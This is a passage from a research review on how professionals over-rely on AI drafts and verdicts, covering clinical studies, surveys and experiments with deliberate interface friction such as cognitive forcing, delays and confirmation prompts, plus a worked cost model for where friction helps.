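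Professionals who use few AI drafts can still rely too heavily on the ones they use. Hu and colleagues describe a 2024 simulation in cancer care in which about 7% of GPT-4's drafts could have caused severe harm or death. If clinicians used a random 20% of 1,000 drafts of that quality, they would start editing 14 dangerous ones and discard the other 56. A clinic could report that its doctors ignored 80% of drafts even if those doctors missed half the errors in the drafts they used.

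Finding out how many errors get through requires comparing the sent messages with the patients' records. Counting edits is not enough, because a doctor can shorten a greeting without noticing a wrong dose two lines below.

Laboratory studies and live pilots measure different steps in the use of AI drafts. Experimenters usually show people the advice, choose cases where it is often wrong, and record what happens next, so an experiment can show how easily a wrong draft misleads someone who reads it. In a clinic, doctors first decide whether to look at the draft at all, so a pilot shows how often they start from a draft. Estimating the harm requires both figures. Better drafts could raise or lower the harm, because they contain fewer errors but doctors will use more of them and may check each one less.

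### Summaries and records that people check only partly

Doctors seem more willing to rely on AI text when it saves them a search. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (2025), Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues had eight physicians answer 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. The physicians had only the medical record for half the patients, and for the other half they also had an AI summary with references to the original notes.

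The summaries made little overall difference. Physicians took 9.45 minutes per patient with a summary and 10.30 without one. They answered 86.7% of the questions correctly with a summary and 88.1% without. Neither difference was statistically significant. Seven of the eight physicians nevertheless expected the summaries to save them time.

Physicians answered 69.5% of the questions from the summary alone when they had one. They did so for 82.7% of questions about earlier heart procedures but only 27.6% of those about reasons to avoid a common type of heart drug. They may have checked the drug questions more carefully because a mistake would be dangerous, or the summaries may have left out the information they needed. Physicians who used the summary for more questions finished sooner, but a summary that contained more of the answers would lead to both more use and faster work.

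Physicians did well when they relied on the summary alone, answering 88.0% of those questions correctly. However, the study included no planted errors, so it does not show whether physicians would have caught one. The references were at the bottom of the summary, and some physicians asked for the source to appear when they hovered over a statement.

Checking is also incomplete outside experiments. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital between January and March 2026. Fifty-six of them used AI, mostly ChatGPT, at least weekly to write documents such as discharge summaries and referral letters. These users reported checking an average of 70% of its output line by line before adding it to a patient's record, and 64% had come across an error that could have affected a patient's care.

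Those who trusted AI more reported checking less of its output (a correlation of −0.31). Trust may lead people to skip checks, but it may also last longer in people who check less, because they find fewer errors. The 64% likewise includes only people who noticed an error. Staff estimated their own checking and may have overstated it to avoid seeming careless, so the true rate may well be below 70%.

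### What expertise, workload and accountability change

The earlier rule for deciding when to follow a source link helps separate these influences. Expertise mainly makes a check more likely to reveal an error, workload makes the time for checking harder to spare, and accountability makes the person who decides bear more of the loss from a wrong decision.

Experts are better at judging documents, with or without AI. In Huotala and colleagues' experiment, researchers screened 73% of papers correctly and students 64%, although both groups scored about the same on a test of scientific literacy. Knowing how papers in the field describe their methods probably helped more than general knowledge of science. But experts find an error only if they look for it. In Wilson and colleagues' exploratory analysis, previous hiring experience did not measurably change how people responded to biased recommendations,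 perhaps because the candidates were equally qualified and experience could not show that a recommendation was wrong.

How much expertise helps may also depend on the form of the advice. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when a clinician can check its output easily, for example by looking at a marked spot on an image. Checking a fluent diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning as making one. If so, an expert should be better at evaluating "this trial had 200 patients" than "this trial is relevant", because she can check the number against a single sentence in the paper. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis, and the reviewed trials did not test it.

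Reliance could also weaken expertise. In a Polish study, 19 experienced doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI detection and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without random assignment, so a change in patients or season might explain some of the drop. If the effect is real, a team that works with AI verdicts every day may slowly lose the judgement it needs to overrule them.

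The effect of workload is harder to assess because none of these studies gave the same professionals both a light and a heavy load. Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute per qualified résumé to match the pace of real recruiters, while Huotala and colleagues set no time limit. The Romanian survey found no significant difference in reported documentation burden between regular AI users and their colleagues, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a meaningful one. The rule predicts that people will check less when each minute is worth more, and the NASA staff with 20 minutes per task said they did.

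Legal liability can push professionals toward accepting AI recommendations as well as toward questioning them. Sánchez points out that a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation and also for ignoring a right one. The body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Sánchez endorses the advice that doctors record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and give a reason beyond the fact that the AI made it.

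Naming a person responsible for a decision does not guarantee that she can detect the AI's bias. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, written by the researchers who ran the résumé experiment, argues that requiring a human in the loop is not enough because people cannot adequately recognise and correct an AI's bias. The experiment's results support this for choices between equally qualified applicants, where reviewing one decision at a time does not reveal bias.

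The workflow determines what can be reviewed later. A second-opinion tool automatically stores the person's first answer, the AI's verdict and the final decision, so a supervisor can see whether the person changed their answer after seeing the verdict. A tool that shows its verdict first stores only the verdict and the final decision. With a filter, no person has made a decision about the rejected documents, but a team can read a random sample of them. In the researcher's case, reading ten of the 60 rejected abstracts at random would take 15 minutes and have a 31% chance of turning up paper A or paper B.

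## Interfaces that slow acceptance on purpose

Reading a sample of rejected abstracts can uncover an AI's mistakes after the fact. Some designers try to prevent those mistakes by adding deliberate friction, which is effort or delay meant to make users think before they request or accept AI output. Most interfaces are instead designed to let people finish a task with as little effort as possible.

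### Where friction can act

An interface can add friction before a reader requests advice, before the advice appears, or before she accepts it. Each design is meant to affect a different mental step.

| Where it acts | What the reader has to do | Mental step it should trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request | Click again to get the advice | Deciding whether she needs help |
| Before the request | Give her own answer first | Forming a judgement to compare with the advice |
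| Before display | Wait | Guessing the answer in the meantime |
| Before display | Work from a partial answer | Reaching the conclusion herself |
| Before acceptance | Confirm the decision | Remembering that she is responsible for it |
| Before acceptance | Explain why she accepts | Finding a reason beyond the AI's opinion |
| Before acceptance | Answer a question about the output | Examining a particular part of it |

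Slowing acceptance doesn't guarantee that a researcher will think more carefully. She could spend a 30-second wait checking her messages instead of forming her own view of an abstract, or type "looks right" in the box for her reason.

The type of friction may affect which of these she does. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an AI's explanation. If so, a wait gives the researcher little new reason to check a verdict, because she loses the 30 seconds either way. Having to pick out the sentence that supports the verdict gives her more reason to check, because finding that sentence is most of the work of checking.

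### Cognitive forcing

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suspected that people seldom examine each AI suggestion and instead settle on a general rule about whether to follow the AI. In *To Trust or to Think*, they tested cognitive forcing functions, which are designs that interrupt this habit. They borrowed the idea from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt doctors' quick judgements.

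Their 199 participants were crowd workers who looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and then a replacement with fewer carbohydrates but a similar flavour. A simulated AI, much simpler to control than a real one, gave the right advice on 75% of the meals. Some participants worked without it. Others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in one version with a note when the AI was unsure. Three further designs added friction:

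- a button that people had to click to see the suggestion
- a first decision without the AI, which people could change after seeing the suggestion
- a 30-second wait, with a message that the AI was processing the image

The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Advice with friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
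| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Friction reduced overreliance from 64% to 48% (p = 0.003), but on meals where the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than people who had no AI. On a stricter measure that also required the best replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not a significant change. The three friction designs did not differ significantly from one another.

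Overall accuracy hardly changed, because friction helped people when the advice was wrong but lost part of that gain by making them less accurate when it was right. A quarter of the scored meals came with wrong advice, so the averages imply that accuracy on the rest was about 72% when people saw the advice immediately and 67% with friction.

According to the paper's abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Most of the support for this comes from correlations, with people resisting wrong advice better in the conditions they trusted and liked less. The average ratings differed little. People found the friction designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but the differences in trust (3.72 and 3.91) and wanting to use the system (3.62 and 3.78) were not significant.

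Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Friction reduced overreliance from 77% to 57% among those who scored high and from 50% to 37% among those who scored low, but only the drop in the high group was significant. The researchers warn that friction might widen the gap between the two groups. The difference in benefit depends on the measure, however. When the AI was wrong, correct ingredient choices rose by 21 percentage points in the high group and 17 in the low group, and both gains were significant. Only the high group improved significantly at getting both the ingredient and its replacement right. That group also trusted and liked the friction designs less than immediate advice, while the low group rated them about the same.

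### Later tests with language models

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested three changes to advice from GPT-4o on 400 people, who answered difficult questions from a law school admission test and estimated how many beans were in a jar. One group saw ordinary advice. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with improbable words highlighted in colour. The fourth saw only a partial answer. For the test questions, it argued for an option without naming it, and for the bean estimates, it left out the last step of the calculation.

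On the law questions, the highlights and the partial answer both made people significantly better at resisting wrong advice. People also seemed to follow less of the right advice, though that drop was not significant. The plain reminder was the only change that significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice people followed, and it did so only on the law questions. None of the three helped with the jars. People also took significantly longer with the partial answer.

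Everyone in this experiment had to answer alone before seeing the advice, so the three changes added to existing friction. Even so, advice raised people's accuracy on the law questions only from 36% to 46%. They would have reached 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found better results from withholding part of the explanation instead of the answer. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance in both tasks, where people can check a suggestion by looking at it closely.

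Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested ways to slow people down just before they accept AI-generated text in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, each with a plan and a draft by GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Before giving their final opinion of the draft, one group had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step of its plan. Another group had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

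People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who imagined a failure missed the most. These two groups differed significantly (p = 0.008), but neither differed significantly from the group that only clicked "Proceed". People who did both exercises rated the friction as the most helpful, but doing both did not help more than looking for assumptions alone. Choosing a design by user ratings would therefore have added work without a measurable benefit.

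The paper's regression makes the result harder to interpret because it links the assumptions exercise to less accurate feedback than clicking "Proceed". It also shows people doing better on drafts with errors, whereas the raw scores show them doing worse. If the analysis coded accurate answers as inaccurate, that would explain both reversals, and the exercise may have helped more than the simple comparison suggests.

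### An extra click for people who beat the model

Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, added friction only where a person seemed to know more than the AI. Their 100 participants first answered five multiple-choice questions on each of four topics: US foreign policy, elementary mathematics, computer science and biology. They then answered ten more on each topic and could press a button to see the answer from GPT-3.5, an older model.

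For about half the participants, the software compared each person's quiz score on a topic with the model's known accuracy. If the person had scored higher, pressing the button on that topic brought up a second button and a message. The message asked whether they really wanted to see the prediction, and gave the model's average score and their own. (The formula printed in the paper has this comparison the wrong way round.)

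| Topic | Model's accuracy | People who got the extra step (of 53) | People's accuracy without selective friction | People's accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign policy | 30% | 42 | 40% | 46% |
| Mathematics | 30% | 49 | 67% | 66% |
| Computer science | 60% | 12 | 55% | 58% |
| Biology | 90% | 0 | 67% | 67% |

The researchers lowered the model's accuracy on foreign policy and computer science. People in the friction group looked at the AI's answer significantly less often on every topic, and their accuracy did not change significantly on any.

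The friction group also asked for less help with biology, even though nobody had faced the extra step there and the model was right nine times out of ten. Collins and colleagues call this a spillover effect. They suggest that people who read that the AI was poor at mathematics assumed it was poor at biology too, or became more confident in themselves. Participants' estimates fit both explanations, since the friction group guessed lower scores for the AI and higher scores for themselves on all four topics. Accuracy in biology did not fall, but people gave up help that could have raised it.

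The message added both information and an extra click, so the experiment cannot show which of them discouraged people. One participant called the message "a major factor" because it compared the two scores. If the information was the main deterrent, a line of text beside the button might have been as effective without the extra click.

Five questions are also a rough test of expertise. Someone guessing at random among four options would beat a model with 30% accuracy about 37% of the time, because two right answers out of five are enough. The software would then wrongly suggest that this person knew the subject better than the AI and discourage them from asking for help.

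### Six ways to slow a chatbot

*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) compared six kinds of friction. Each of the 24 participants wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words: one with each friction, one with an ordinary chatbot and one with no AI. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o. Participants rated how much each paragraph felt like their own on a five-point scale, and later tried to recall what they had written.

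| Friction | What the user had to do | Gain in ownership over the ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Elenchus | Respond to questions, because the chatbot gave no answers | 2.25 |
| Think Multiplier | Write at least 20 words to get a reply about half as long | 1.92 |
| Less is More | Build a paragraph from replies of one sentence each | 1.38 |
| Timer Lockout | Unlock the reply again every 15 seconds, with copying disabled | 1.21 |
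| User Echo | Draft a response before seeing the chatbot's | 1.04 |
| Hold Reveal | Hold down four keys to keep the reply visible | 1.00 |

All six interfaces increased workload and made the task take longer than writing without AI. People took about six and a half minutes with Think Multiplier, compared with just over three with the ordinary chatbot.

Friction helped people remember what they had written, though not in every version. They recalled 38% of their text after using the ordinary chatbot, 78% after Elenchus and 88% after writing alone. User Echo made people write down their own ideas but did not improve recall significantly. Chen and Gero suggest this was because people could still copy the complete text the chatbot then wrote. If so, making the researcher write down her own opinion of an abstract may not stop her from accepting the next thing she reads without much thought.

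The study did not include both correct and incorrect advice, so it shows how friction changes people's involvement but not whether it helps them catch errors. None of the six designs prompted people to check an answer before accepting it.

### A pop-up that doctors did not remark on

Hallaert, Albrecq and colleagues (2026), in *Unseen but Influential*, tested a much lighter form of friction on ten general practitioners. Each doctor worked through two written cases in a mock patient record system, which offered a diagnosis GPT-4 had produced beforehand. In one case, the diagnosis appeared as soon as the doctor clicked a button. In the other, a pop-up first warned doctors about their responsibility, and the system then asked whether they agreed with the diagnosis. Doctors could edit the diagnosis in both cases.

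Seven of the ten participants edited the diagnosis in the version with the pop-up, and three of them also edited it in the version without it. Yet in interviews afterwards, none of the ten reported a difference between the two versions. The paper concludes that friction may influence people's decisions without their noticing.

The evidence for that influence is weak. The reported p-value of 0.046 depends on the four doctors who edited only with the pop-up. An exact test, which is better suited to such small numbers, gives 0.125. The doctors' pupils also widened more with the pop-up, a possible sign of mental effort, but that difference was not significant either (p = 0.11).

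Hallaert and colleagues did not measure whether the edits improved the diagnoses. Asking doctors directly whether they agree may prompt them to edit correct diagnoses as well as wrong ones. Some doctors also accepted a diagnosis they disagreed with, despite having the chance to object.

### Catching three mistakes and losing six right verdicts

Friction often makes people accept less advice, both right and wrong, so it can leave them worse off even when overreliance falls. Suppose, in an invented example, that the researcher's screening tool is right about 80 of her 100 abstracts. A new version makes her confirm every verdict, and her overreliance falls by about as much as Buçinca and colleagues found.

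| | Without friction | With friction |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts she accepts (of 80) | 76 | 70 |
| Wrong verdicts she accepts (of 20) | 16 | 13 |
| Her wrong decisions | 20 | 23 |

Her overreliance falls from 80% to 65%, which would look like a success if a paper reported only that figure. She catches three more of the AI's mistakes but overrules six more of its correct verdicts, so she makes three more wrong decisions in total. Her d′, a measure from signal detection theory, is about 0.8 in both columns, so the friction has made her less willing to accept advice but no better at judging it. If each confirmation takes 15 seconds, the confirmations also take up 25 minutes of her hour.

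Friction would still be worthwhile if catching one of the AI's mistakes mattered more than twice as much as overruling one of its correct verdicts. That may be true of "reject" verdicts, since missing a relevant paper is as bad for her as reading five useless ones. It is not true of "keep" verdicts, because wrongly overruling one loses a relevant paper.

### What targeted friction has to know

A designer can use the same reasoning to decide where friction belongs. Leaving aside the time it takes, friction on a verdict helps when

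p × g × W > (1 − p) × h × R

Here *p* is the probability that the verdict is wrong, *g* is how much friction lowers acceptance of wrong verdicts, and *h* is how much it lowers acceptance of right ones. *W* is the harm from accepting a wrong verdict, and *R* is the harm from overruling a right one. In the example, *g* is 3/20 = 0.15 and *h* is 6/80 = 0.075.

| Verdict | Costs | Friction helps if the chance of an error is above |
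|---|---|---|
| Any, if both kinds of mistake are equally bad | W = R | 33% |
| Reject | W = 5R | 9% |
| Keep | R = 5W | 71% |

The tool in the example is wrong 20% of the time. If that rate holds for both rejections and "keep" verdicts, slowing every rejection would help the researcher, but slowing every "keep" would harm her. Choosing which kind to slow would require only knowing how often the verdicts are wrong and which mistakes do more harm, so the tool would not have to identify the individual wrong verdicts.

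To do better than that, the software needs a separate estimate of *p* for each verdict. The model's own confidence is a poor source, because models are often confident when they are wrong. Collins and colleagues used the model's accuracy on each topic, which is more reliable but cannot identify which four in ten computer science answers are wrong. A review team could do something similar by running the tool on abstracts that people have already screened and comparing error rates for different kinds of paper, such as trials that used apps instead of text messages. The team would need many abstracts, because two errors in 20 are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%, which could be above or below the 9% threshold.

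The software also needs to estimate whether the reader can do better than the AI. If she cannot answer the question, slowing her down only wastes her time or leads her to replace one wrong answer with another. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people using interfaces that slowed acceptance gave a wrong answer of their own on about a quarter of the meals where the AI was wrong.

Designers also have to measure *g* and *h* in the same experiment, using both right and wrong advice. If every answer in the test contained a planted error, any friction would look effective, even an instruction to reject everything.

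Adding friction to only some verdicts can also affect how readers treat the rest. Readers may conclude that verdicts without friction are safe, much as they may trust text without a doubt highlight. Or they may become suspicious of everything, as people in the selective friction study seem to have done with biology. An experiment on targeted friction therefore has to check how readers treat the verdicts without friction too.

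### Workarounds, fatigue and people who refuse

People find ways to avoid the thinking that friction is meant to prompt. In Chen and Gero's study, one participant reached the 20-word minimum by adding long strings of repeated letters, although the software rejected some kinds of padding. Another pasted the chatbot's earlier text into new prompts. People who could see a reply for only 15 seconds asked for shorter replies. That was sensible given the timer, but a researcher who asked for shorter summaries would see fewer of the caveats she needs.

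Friction may also lose its effect with repetition. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* points to alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded. If a tool that is wrong about 3% of abstracts asks the researcher to confirm every verdict, 97 of every 100 verdicts she confirms will be correct, and she will soon click without reading. A 30-second wait for each of 100 verdicts would take 50 minutes of her hour. The experiments here lasted about an hour or less, and the doctors saw the pop-up only once, so these studies cannot show how much of the effect would last through a month of screening.

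In *Drag or Traction* (Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues, 2026), six designers looked for product ideas with a tool that ran on GPT-4o. The tool first showed its ideas normally, then with every second word hidden, then one word at a time, and finally as cryptic metaphors. One designer coped with the hidden words and the word-by-word display but gave up on the metaphors. The paper describes this as friction fatigue, but all six saw the formats in this order, so the designer may have been tired or may simply have disliked metaphors.

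The six reacted very differently to the same friction. One used the delay to come up with ideas before reading the AI's, and found the metaphors liberating. Another picked out keywords from AI text anyway, so the missing words hardly mattered. A third, who copied the AI's ideas word for word when there was no friction, rejected every kind of friction as annoying. Kocaballi and colleagues suggest that the people who most need friction may be the least likely to accept it.

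Some of these differences may come from how willing people are to think in general. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a study of 1,000 students in which willingness to think influenced scepticism towards ChatGPT more than the desire to find out whether a particular claim was accurate. According to the same article, how much a person relies on AI can also depend heavily on the task.

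Designers have proposed several replies to these problems:

- **Use friction rarely.** Buçinca and colleagues suggest reserving it for the few decisions where it is likely to improve the result, based on the AI's uncertainty and the user's motivation.
- **Explain it.** Kocaballi and colleagues would tell users that a tool shows fragments to help them build ideas, so that they do not take the gaps for a fault.
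- **Share the work.** A tool could start with a partial answer and offer a button that explains the rest.
- **Adapt to tiredness.** The interface could ask for less effort as a session goes on.
- **Let people turn it off.** Many of Chen and Gero's participants wanted to switch between reflective questions and direct help. ChatGPT has had an optional study mode of this kind since July 2025.

The last reply makes friction easier to accept but lets people who rely too much on AI opt out. It also conflicts with reducing friction for tired users, who may be the most likely to accept a wrong verdict. A review team could agree on the friction before screening starts, for example by requiring anyone who rejects a borderline paper to mark the sentence that rules it out. That rule would add friction only where a mistake would have serious consequences, and would leave a record that a colleague could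 check.
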